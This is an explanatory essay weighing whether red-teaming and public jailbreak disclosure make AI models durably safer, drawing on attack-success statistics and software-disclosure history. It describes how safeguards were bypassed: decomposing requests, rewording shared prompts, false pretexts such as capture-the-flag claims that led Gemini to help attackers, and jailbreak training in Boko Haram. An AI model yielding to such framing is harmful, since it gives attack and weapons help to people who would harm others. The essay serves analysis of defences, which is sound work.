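# Whether adversarial red-teaming and public jailbreak disclosure produce durable AI safety gains

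## Red-teaming, jailbreaks and the meaning of a lasting gain

Red-teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system, with its owner's consent or in the public interest, to find failures so that someone can fix them. The name comes from American war games, in which "blue teams" played against enemy "red teams". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, computer security adopted the term for exercises in which skilled hackers try to break into a network. AI developers then borrowed it for sessions in which testers try to make a model produce something it should not. Much of that work is looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards and obtain output they should have blocked, such as malicious code or help with a weapon. Some testers tell only the developer what they found, and others post it online.

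People in the field disagree about whether red-teaming and public jailbreak disclosure make AI systems safer for long. CSET argues that red-teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it. A test can prove that a weakness exists, but not that none remains. Any improvement has to come from what the developer does next, and a developer can fix the reported weakness while leaving similar ones open. However, developers need to know about a failure before they can repair it. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, describe testers who used "visual synonyms" to get sexual images past the filters of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. OpenAI strengthened the filters before release.

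People also disagree about whether to publish jailbreaks. Ahmad and colleagues warn that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, while CSET points to cybersecurity, where it considers public disclosure essential to software security.

### How a red-team exercise runs

The organisers first choose which harms to test for by threat modelling, or working out who might use the system to hurt whom, and how. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and gave more weight to misinformation and biased images for DALL-E 3. The choice of harm determines whom to recruit. Judging whether a synthesis route would work, for example, takes a chemist rather than a security engineer. Outside testers also reduce the conflict of interest in a company examining its own product.

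Testers next get access to the model. Those who receive an early version without safeguards learn what it can do, but their findings may be out of date by the time the developer finishes it. Those who attack the released product face every safeguard a real attacker would, but the public already has it by then. Testers then work by hand, with automated attackers, or with both. Automated attackers produce far more attempts, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) notes that they tend either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that fail.

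Each tester records the prompt, the output, the type of harm and a severity rating. The organisers grade these records against the developer's policies and report the confirmed failures, and the developer changes the training, the filters or the policy. The system is then tested again to check whether the changes worked. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI took prompts from its red-teamers as seeds, had GPT-4 generate many more like them, and used the enlarged set to check that the system refused or rewrote such requests. Rerunning such a set on the next model takes little effort.

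A recent example shows that red-teaming results can depend on how strictly they are graded. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes 74 hours of testing by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which sent more than 6,500 requests to try to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. The firm reported 11 candidate breaks. On review, one was judged to be permitted work, namely finding and patching a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into pieces that each looked harmless. Six of the ten produced no working attack, and four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic concluded that nobody had obtained a complete attack from Fable 5.1 alone and that the firm had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattack. The published verdict is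 Anthropic's own, and a stricter grader could have counted the four assisted attacks as successes.

### How safeguards block misuse

Safeguards are all the measures that stop misuse of a model. Refusal training works on the model itself. After the model has learnt to predict text, the developer trains it further on harmful requests, rewarding answers that decline and penalising answers that help. This gives the model a strong tendency to refuse, which can lapse. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an old model from Meta, 50 harmful requests without any trick in the wording. None of their three automated graders found a harmful answer when each request was tried once. After a hundred tries at each request, one grader, which scored answers on how specific and convincing they were, found a harmful answer to half of the requests.

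A classifier is a separate AI system that checks prompts or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic writes rules in ordinary language about what to allow, generates artificial examples from them, and trains its classifiers on those examples. The rules should allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. Every such rule also leads to some false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. For example, Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers more often lack the source. This also blocks defenders who have a good reason to examine a compiled program. On most interfaces, an older model answers the flagged request instead.

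Monitoring deals with abuse that gets past the other defences. The developer looks for patterns of abuse across many conversations and bans accounts, which no single refusal can do. Developers can also look for threats elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, pays contractors to search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and runs a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Monitoring often acts after the first harmful answer has gone out. It is also unavailable to the developer of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall or patch the released copies, and anyone who runs one can leave out the classifiers.

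Jailbreaks are easy to confuse with prompt injections, so Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote a post distinguishing the two (Willison (2024)). A prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, making the agent act against its user's wishes. In Willison's definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, the attack depends on software that joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. The user is the victim of a prompt injection but the attacker in a jailbreak. Developers have made injections much harder. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) agreed that training had helped, but still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible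 damage, because 6,000 failed attempts on an earlier model did not guarantee that the next attempt would fail.

### What an attack success rate measures

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output under stated test conditions. Many studies really count requests: they try each one several times and score a success if any try works. The number of tries then matters enormously. If each independent try succeeds with probability $p$, all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

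$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has an independent $p = 1\%$ chance of success, someone who spends an afternoon making $k = 100$ attempts has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once.

Published comparisons have gone wrong by giving attacks different numbers of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack and 31% for an older one, but the new attack had 392 tries at each request and the older one had a single try. The researchers also sent unaltered harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers more random, and reached a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 elaborate jailbreaks in an earlier survey had scored 88% on that model, with a slightly different grader.

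Real tries are not independent, however, and the formula can err in both directions. One reason is that some requests are much harder to unlock than others. Suppose half the requests in a test yield 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate per try is still 1%, but a hundred tries now unlock about 43% of the requests instead of 63%. A failed first try makes it more likely that the request is one of the hard ones. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the pattern on jailbreaks of several leading models. The formula held for each request taken alone, but the average over all requests rose far more slowly because a few were very hard to unlock. Test results for Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates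 for strong injections of 4.7% at one try, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. Independent tries would have given about 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred.

Attackers also learn, so the fiftieth try may be much better than the first. An attack is called adaptive when somebody designs or adjusts it for a particular defence. Anthropic tests for this with an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls, gets feedback on which ones the safeguards block, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another route. A live service, however, may ban the account at the fifth try.

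Attack success rates also depend on the setting and the grader. VentureBeat reports that one injection attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. On a system with a graphical interface and no safeguards, it succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. Nguyen and colleagues scored attacks that translate requests into rare languages. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a grader checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. Of 50 answers they inspected from one model, 31 had only translated the question back into English.

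Low attack success rates need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence a perfect score provides when a model is either risky or half as likely to comply with a harmful prompt. If the risky version would comply with one prompt in a hundred, 520 refusals out of 520 prompts reduce the odds that the model is risky about fourteenfold. If it would comply with one in a thousand, a reader who started at even odds should still put the probability that the model is risky at roughly 44%. A perfect score on a fixed list of prompts is therefore very weak evidence that a model is safe from rare, catastrophic failures. Testing by skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence, provided their methods distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. On Kaur's illustrative figures, if a type of campaign breaks 90%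 of risky models and 10% of safe ones, a single failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as refusals to some 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, but if it breaks 90% of both, its failure provides none.

### Four tests of durability

A durable gain is an improvement that still holds against new variants of an attack and in later models. Four tests, roughly in order of difficulty, distinguish it from a patch.

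1. **The reported technique stays blocked.** Developers can check this by re-running the original prompts. They need to keep doing so, since they change their models and filters often and an update can undo an old repair.
2. **Variants of the technique are blocked too.** A filter that has in effect memorised the reported prompts passes the first test and fails here. Only adaptive attacks give a fair trial.
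3. **Later models keep the protection.** This takes the same test on successive models. When Anthropic altered its automated attack suite in 2026, it re-ran the older models on the new version, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Tested without its extra safeguards, though, the underlying model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent predecessors had. One layer can hold while another slips.
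4. **The cheapest working attack costs more than before.** Cost here means expert hours, number of tries, money, or the need for a second model. The average attack matters less, because attackers copy whatever is cheapest. A universal jailbreak is so serious for this reason: one investment pays for every later request.

A classifier that blocked every question about chemistry would pass all four, so a gain counts for little unless false positives stay tolerable.

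Whether real harm falls is a separate question, and the hardest to measure. The harm happens outside the conversation, often long afterwards, and the people who cause it do not report which model they used. The most serious kinds are so rare that a year without any proves almost nothing. A safeguard may also work without reducing harm, because an attacker can get the same help from another model or a library. CSET adds that testing a model in isolation cannot show what its answers would achieve against a particular target. The best evidence is in developers' own usage records, and outsiders mostly have to rely on developers' accounts of them. For example, SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic reviewed a claimed jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 and found no sign in recent usage that anyone had obtained truly dangerous content.

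### Ways of disclosing a jailbreak

Full disclosure means publishing a flaw without waiting for a fix. Coordinated disclosure means telling the developer first and publishing after a fix or an agreed delay. Private reporting means telling only the developer, which keeps the technique from attackers but also from other developers whose models may share the flaw. Software security researchers argued over the same three approaches in the 2000s, mainly about whether publication speeds up repairs more than it speeds up attacks.

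## What disclosure did for software security

### From secrecy to deadlines

Someone who found a security flaw in a program used to tell the vendor and wait as long as the repair took. The CERT Coordination Center, which opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, often acted as a go-between. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, describes how frustration with slow vendors in the 1990s led to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where researchers posted flaws, sometimes with instructions for exploiting them. Some vendors also threatened to sue. According to Happe and Cito (2025), in *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security*, researchers often turned to full disclosure after a bad experience with private reporting.

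Fixed deadlines became the compromise. CERT's 2000 policy gave vendors 45 days, with extensions for difficult repairs. Since 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, has given vendors 90 days to release a fix and then waited another 30 before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days. People first called this "responsible disclosure", but the industry now prefers "coordinated" because the older name implied that anyone who did otherwise was irresponsible.

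Vendors sometimes needed far longer than these deadlines allow. Ozment lists 14 flaws that more than one person reported to Microsoft between 2000 and 2004. The company took between 43 and 758 days to release the fixes, and more than 90 days for eight. These flaws are probably not typical, since a long wait leaves more time for a second person to report the same flaw.

### Rescorla's case against hunting for flaws

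Everyone in this argument assumed that someone should be finding flaws. In 2004, Eric Rescorla questioned that assumption in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* by comparing the downsides of disclosing flaws with those of keeping quiet about them.

Suppose an honest researcher reports a flaw and the vendor announces it together with a fix. Many users take months to install the fix, and in the meantime attackers who have read the announcement break into their machines. Call the cost of these break-ins $C_{\text{pub}}$. Now suppose the researcher keeps quiet. Perhaps nobody ever finds the flaw again, and it does no harm. But if an attacker finds it, there is first a period of secret break-ins, costing $C_{\text{priv}}$, until somebody notices. The vendor then announces a fix and the public break-ins follow anyway. If $p$ is the probability that an attacker finds the flaw, disclosure reduces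 the expected harm only when

$$p\,(C_{\text{priv}}+C_{\text{pub}}) > C_{\text{pub}}.$$

This condition is hard to meet. If secret break-ins did a quarter as much damage as public ones, for example, $p$ would have to be above 80%. Rescorla expected the secret period to be short, because attackers who use a flaw widely will eventually hit a machine with a watchful administrator.

The value of $p$ depends on how many flaws the program contains. When there are only a few, honest and malicious searchers often find the same ones, and each repair leaves attackers noticeably less to find, but both effects nearly disappear if the supply of flaws is practically endless. Rescorla therefore used a US government database to check whether people found flaws more slowly as programs got older. He found no clear slowdown in any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1. Even when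 he pooled 1,391 flaws in a way that exaggerated any decline, the half-life was about two and a half years.

Keeping flaws secret would postpone the damage even if attackers eventually rediscovered every one. Rescorla calculated that, if people discount future harm by 3% a year, an attacker's discovery would have to cause about 12% more harm than a researcher's to justify disclosing now. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not show enough improvement in security to justify the effort of finding and publishing flaws.

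Rescorla limited this conclusion to new examples of known kinds of flaw. Research into new kinds might well be worthwhile. The calculation also changes if a vendor can repair a flaw without revealing it, which was difficult in 2004 because attackers were rumoured to take patches apart to find the flaws being fixed.

### Whether the stock of flaws shrinks

Rescorla's database was unreliable about when each flaw had entered a program. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter got better dates from the complete record of code changes for OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers give priority to security. Of the 140 flaws reported in it over seven and a half years, 62% were already in the version the study began with. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Only one of the seven statistical models the researchers tried fitted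 the data acceptably. By that model's estimate, about two thirds of the older flaws had already been found.

So searching for flaws can reduce their number, but slowly. Half of the older flaws reported took more than two and a half years to be found. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking, so some of the fall in reported flaws could reflect waning interest. They also chose OpenBSD as a favourable case, because if even its developers had made no progress, others were unlikely to have done better.

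In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but the newer code was not necessarily safer than the old. The improvement seems to come from people fixing flaws in code that stays in place. At least 61% of the lines in the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter examined had not changed since the first. AI models benefit less from this process, because a developer who trains a new model from scratch replaces all the parameters and must repeat any repair made through training, although filters and test prompts can carry over.

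Spring (2023) concludes in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that finding and removing flaws makes sense if few remain, but that if many remain and will continue to, the money is better spent on distributing patches quickly and building systems that can withstand a break-in. Old flaws do remain. For example, *OpenBSD ftpd* (2026), a post on the blog ai × security, mentions a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD in connection with Anthropic's Mythos model.

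### Whether attackers find the same flaws

Rescorla's other premise was that two people rarely find the same flaw. A reader on a mailing list objected almost immediately, writing that long experience suggested the opposite. Rescorla replied that the question was open and that nobody had studied it enough.

Ozment looked for rediscovered flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins, which sometimes credited several people with the same flaw, and checked with the finders that they had worked independently. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used much larger sets of records from Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, an encryption library. They counted a serious flaw as rediscovered if two parties had reported it before it became public.

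*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, obtained by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. A zero-day is a flaw with no public fix, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Because the owners had kept these flaws secret, the researchers could see how many of them other people found and made public.

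| Study | Flaws | Time allowed for a second finder | Share found again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozment | 182 Microsoft flaws | Until the fix came out | 7.7% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | Until the flaw became public | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | Until the flaw became public | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | Until the flaw became public | 21.9% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private zero-days | 90 days | 0.9% |
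| Ablon and Bogart | Private zero-days | One year | 5.8% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private zero-days | 14 years | 40% |

The two 2017 studies probably differ because they covered different people looking for different kinds of flaws. People who report flaws in popular products often use similar tools, so they tend to find the same ones. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The people behind RAND's collection wanted flaws that would stay secret, and theirs lasted 6.9 years on average. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that this collection is small and may be unusual, and that a flaw becoming public is a different event from a rival finding it in secret. The other studies have the same problem because they count honest people who reported what they found. None of them measures how often attackers find the same flaws, which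 is what Rescorla's $p$ stands for.

Under Rescorla's inequality, Android's 21.9% rediscovery rate would make disclosure worthwhile only if secret break-ins did about 3.6 times as much damage as public ones. At 5.8%, they would have to do about 16 times as much, and at 40%, one and a half times. Ozment was right that rediscovery is too common to ignore, but these rates do not justify publication by themselves if many machines stay unpatched. The case for disclosure became much stronger as updates became automatic, which reduces the damage from public break-ins ($C_{\text{pub}}$), as Rescorla had expected.

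AI may also be raising the rediscovery rate. The blog post *Vulnerability Finding* cites news that an Anthropic model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with little prompting. If attackers and defenders run similar models over the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and the older figures for the rediscovery rate will be too low.

### When publishing pays

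Rescorla left out one common argument for disclosure, that embarrassment makes vendors do better, because there was no good data on it. Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues tested part of this argument in 2004 by comparing immediate publication with publication after a delay. According to Ozment's summary, immediate publication made vendors patch sooner and made them more likely to patch at all. It also increased attacks, so total harm could rise or fall.

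Arora, Telang and Hao Xu then built a mathematical model of the choice. In it, neither immediate publication nor permanent secrecy is best for society. Vendors left to themselves patch too slowly, and the best policy is a deadline somewhat shorter than they would like. Ozment supports that conclusion but complains that the model does not properly weigh the cost of early publication against the risk of rediscovery. In another model, by Hasan Cavusoglu and colleagues, the best deadline depends on how hard the patch is to make, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software. If a flaw affects several vendors, no deadline can guarantee that they all fix it. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models raises the same difficulty.

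A simple inequality brings these effects together. Let $a$ be the daily harm from attackers who have the technique anyway, because they already know it or would find it themselves. Let $n$ be the additional daily harm from people who learn it from the publication. Systems stay exposed for $E_0$ days if nobody publishes and $E_1$ days if somebody does. Publishing pays when

$$a\,(E_0-E_1) > n\,E_1.$$

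The left side is the harm avoided through faster and wider fixes, and the right side is the harm from new attackers while systems remain exposed. Each day after a partial fix counts as a fraction of a day. For example, if attackers can still do 40% of the damage they did before, each day counts as 0.4 days.

As an illustration, suppose that over one year $a=1$ and $n=5$, so that publication multiplies the daily harm by six until there is a fix. Suppose also that the vendor takes 120 days to fix the flaw after a private report but only 10 days if the flaw is public, and that the fix is complete. Publishing avoids $1\times(120-10)=110$ units of harm and causes $5\times10=50$, a net reduction of 60 units.

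If the other numbers stay the same but the fix leaves 40% of the exposure in place, the exposure over the year is $120+0.4\times245=218$ days without publication and $10+0.4\times355=152$ days with it. Publishing then avoids 66 units of harm but causes 760. With these numbers, publishing reduces total harm only if the fix removes at least about 97% of the exposure, even though the vendor responds twelve times faster.

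Publication could still prevent more harm than it causes, because outside researchers who read about the flaw might develop a better fix than the vendor would have made alone. If their work reduced the remaining exposure to 5%, while a private report would have left it at 40%, publishing would avoid about 190 units of harm and cause about 139. This is the best argument for publishing flaws that are hard to fix, but it depends on the better fix arriving quickly, and the calculation assumes the vendor has it on the tenth day.

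Coordinated disclosure tries to speed up fixes without attracting more attackers, by using the threat of a deadline to hurry the vendor. New attackers gain nothing if the fix is complete and everyone has installed it by the time the details come out, but if the fix is partial, they can still exploit the flaws that remain. In 2015 a security firm disclosed a group of flaws in Stagefright, a part of Android that handles media files. One of them let an attacker take over a phone just by sending it a message. Herr and colleagues note that the patch for that flaw did not fix many related ones, and that other people later rediscovered several of these.

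### Why AI may be different

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned AI researchers against taking their views on publication from software security. In 2019, OpenAI had held back the largest version of its text generator GPT-2 and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics also borrowed from software security, arguing that malicious users would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them.

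Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers and defenders would each gain from a publication. Attackers gain little if they could have discovered the knowledge themselves or cannot use it. Publication most helps those who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a group the paper places in a "Goldilocks zone." Defenders gain only if a good solution exists and they can get it to everyone who needs it. Software usually meets both conditions, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe also assume that attackers would probably find software flaws without the publication, but the rediscovery studies give that assumption only moderate support.

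Other fields have no such easy repairs. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that many misuses of AI are similarly hard to fix. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. This works because people recognise each other by voice, which no software patch can change. Software that detects artificial voices would have to listen in on calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave aside the wider benefits of open science, which could still justify publication.

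Jailbreaks do not fit neatly into this argument, because the weakness is in a digital system rather than in social habits. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, one fix reaches every user at once without anyone installing anything. Most software vendors cannot do this. The developer can also make the change quietly, and Rescorla thought that finding and fixing flaws might be worthwhile under that condition. Attackers never receive a patch to analyze, although they can see that an old prompt has stopped working and try variations. Open-weight models are more like the locks, because the developer cannot change the copies that people already have.

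Jailbreaks are harder to fix completely than typical software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system" or whether a superficial change would remove it. A typical software flaw sits in particular lines of code, and correcting them stops every attack that relied on the mistake. A jailbreak exploits the model's intended ability to understand requests however people phrase them. The developer can block one prompt within hours, but an attacker can reword it, translate it or divide it into harmless-looking parts. A broader rule blocks more of these variants but also more innocent requests. A hosted model can therefore be patched very quickly and still be vulnerable to many attacks based on a published jailbreak.

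What the researcher publishes matters too. Using a finished prompt takes almost no skill, so publishing one helps a very large group of people who could never have written it. A general description of the weakness is useful mainly to people who can turn it into a working attack, some of whom would have found the weakness anyway. Either may be enough for a developer to begin a repair, but the finished prompt adds far more to $n$ if many people with harmful aims are looking for one to copy.

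## Jailbreak prompts shared online and their use by criminals

In 2023, anyone with a web browser could copy a working jailbreak for ChatGPT, so that year is a fairly direct test of whether publishing jailbreaks makes misuse easier. Evidence about real attacks since then is harder to interpret because criminals have had several other ways to get help from AI models.

### The open trade of 2023

People began sharing jailbreaks soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts posted over the following year, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mostly on the labels users had given them.

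Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, and Shen and colleagues concluded that amateurs did most of the sharing. A few accounts were much more persistent. The busiest refined and posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, and moved on to GPT-4 and Google's Bard when those appeared.

The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families were small, and an average of two accounts shared each one over 42 days. The eleven largest families circulated for 208 days on average, with 24 accounts spreading each one across seven sites. Most started on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites about three weeks later. One family spread far more slowly because its users on Discord, fearing detection, asked each other not to repost it. It took 142 days to reach Reddit, and its last recorded prompt appeared 17 days later. These users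 evidently expected publicity to get their prompts blocked, though this is only one case.

Shen and colleagues tested five prompts from each of the eleven large families on six models with 390 forbidden questions, asking each question five times. They counted a response as a success only if it answered the question rather than describing the topic in general terms. Without a jailbreak, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, answered 0.7% of the requests about fraud and 8.7% of those about malware. With an average jailbreak it answered 63.2% and 64.0%, and with the best one it answered all of them.

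A beginner who copied a prompt at random therefore had a good chance of success, and could improve those odds by reading the comments or using JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. Most of the prompts were meant for ChatGPT, but the best ones also worked on other companies' models, succeeding 91.0% of the time on Google's PaLM 2. Dolly, an open-weight model from the software company Databricks, answered 85.7% of the questions without a jailbreak.

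Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5. The overall rates below include topics such as legal advice and political lobbying, which the model often answered even without a jailbreak prompt.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
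| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The first prompt in the most widespread family of jailbreaks appeared on Reddit in January. Some of these jailbreaks had therefore been public for months when the June version came out, and they still worked. Publishing software vulnerabilities made vendors patch them sooner, but publishing these jailbreaks did not lead to a quick fix.

The November repair was also shallow, because it blocked most of the known prompts but not their variants. The new version refused even to add one and one when the request was wrapped in an old jailbreak, so Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI may have learnt to recognise them from the same public forums, which would be a benefit of publication. But small changes to the wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much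 as 85.7%, and the researchers usually needed fewer than ten rewordings to beat a prompt's original rate. Three prompts from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time without any rewording.

Safeguards have improved a great deal since 2023, when the three add-on filters that Shen and colleagues tested reduced the average success rate of jailbreaks by at most 9.1 percentage points. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks against the classifier that screens Anthropic's Claude models for dangerous biology. Most got almost nothing past it, even though many came from experienced red-teamers. Someone who pastes in an old prompt from a website is now very unlikely to get help with a biological weapon from Claude. Phishing and ordinary malware are harder to block because much of that work looks like legitimate writing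 or programming.

### How attackers have used AI models

The Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks state-backed hackers and criminals, and regularly reports on how they use Gemini, Google's AI model. In these reports, published jailbreaks mostly fail. Its *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) described the attempts as "Basic and based on publicly available prompts". According to Computer Weekly, Google had seen only a "handful" of cases. In one, a state-backed group pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini and added requests for code. Gemini wrote a simple script to convert data from one format to another, but refused to write the same script in a different programming language. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* adds that attackers failed to find new techniques. A "handful" is too vague to give a failure rate, and it excludes any attempts that Google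 missed.

Attackers had more success when they lied about who they were. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already broken into. Gemini refused, but when the group claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a legal hacking competition, Gemini gave it information that could help with an attack. The group then used the same excuse in many other requests. Iranian hackers pretended to be students finishing a university project when Gemini refused their requests.

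These lies count as jailbreaks when they work, but they have little in common with the long scripts that people traded in 2023. An attacker can think of one without a published prompt, although some may have picked up the idea online. They are also hard to block, because a real contestant might ask the same question. Google banned the accounts and strengthened its classifiers and the model, but it gave no figures on whether the same excuses still work. Attackers kept trying them. Google described hackers posing as security researchers in February 2026 and as experts auditing a router in May.

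Many attackers did not need to get past a safeguard because they used Gemini for ordinary tasks, such as researching targets, translating messages and fixing their own code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes malware that prompted Gemini to write a short program that would download and run a file. Google judged that the request would probably not look malicious to anyone who did not know where it came from. A group linked to China used Gemini several days a week, even though Gemini refused requests that plainly broke the rules. Keeping jailbreaks secret would not have prevented this kind of misuse.

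Other attackers avoided the developer's safeguards by using a different model or someone else's account. In June 2025, Google found that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using AI-assisted malware against Ukraine. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, to generate commands for listing information about the infected computer and copying documents from it. It accessed the model through the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen credentials. Google did not mention a jailbreak, and generating such common commands may not have needed one.

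Criminals also sell access to AI models. One service, Xanthorox, advertised a private model built for writing malware and phishing messages. Google found that the service actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google classed it among services that use jailbroken models but did not say how the jailbreak worked or whether it had been public. Such services also need API keys, the credentials that let software use a paid model, and criminals steal these from legitimate customers.

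Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers who used free programs from the code-sharing site GitHub to open many accounts automatically and spread their requests across them. Publication did make misuse easier in these cases, but the published material was software for getting accounts, not jailbreaks. An attacker with a steady supply of new accounts loses little when a developer bans one, so this software weakens account bans, one of the few safeguards that work against harmless-looking requests.

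The same account includes the first case in which Google believes criminals used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. They planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google discovered it and helped the vendor respond. Google did not identify the model but thinks it was not Gemini. Without knowing the model, nobody outside the group can tell whether the criminals needed a jailbreak.

### Training in jailbreaks

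The most worrying reports of misuse concern Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They said both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other well-known models to plan attacks, repair weapons and design explosive devices.

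The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that Islamic State has taught jailbreaking since 2023 and trained Boko Haram commanders in it. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports that one former fighter told Juelich that foreign trainers gathered the leaders in a room and demonstrated the tools with a projector. The recruits received encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting past restrictions, ASIS International reports, and the factions set up AI teams of five to twenty people.

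The former members described several ways around safeguards. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists jailbreaking, deceptive prompts and multiple accounts, and Arise News' *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots To Build Bombs, Plan Attacks* describes fighters who disguised dangerous requests as legitimate projects. None of these reports traces the jailbreaks to a public source, so the trainers may have copied them from a forum or worked them out themselves. Some uses may not have needed a jailbreak. For example, the group asked AI tools for ideas after a defensive trench stopped an assault on a military base.

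ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as concluding that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), so the former members could describe only the models and safeguards they had encountered before leaving the group. They were also relying on memory, and a fighter may not know whether a chatbot's advice made a bomb more effective. Still, the interviews are good evidence that a violent group thought jailbreaking was worth teaching and that its members found the instruction useful.

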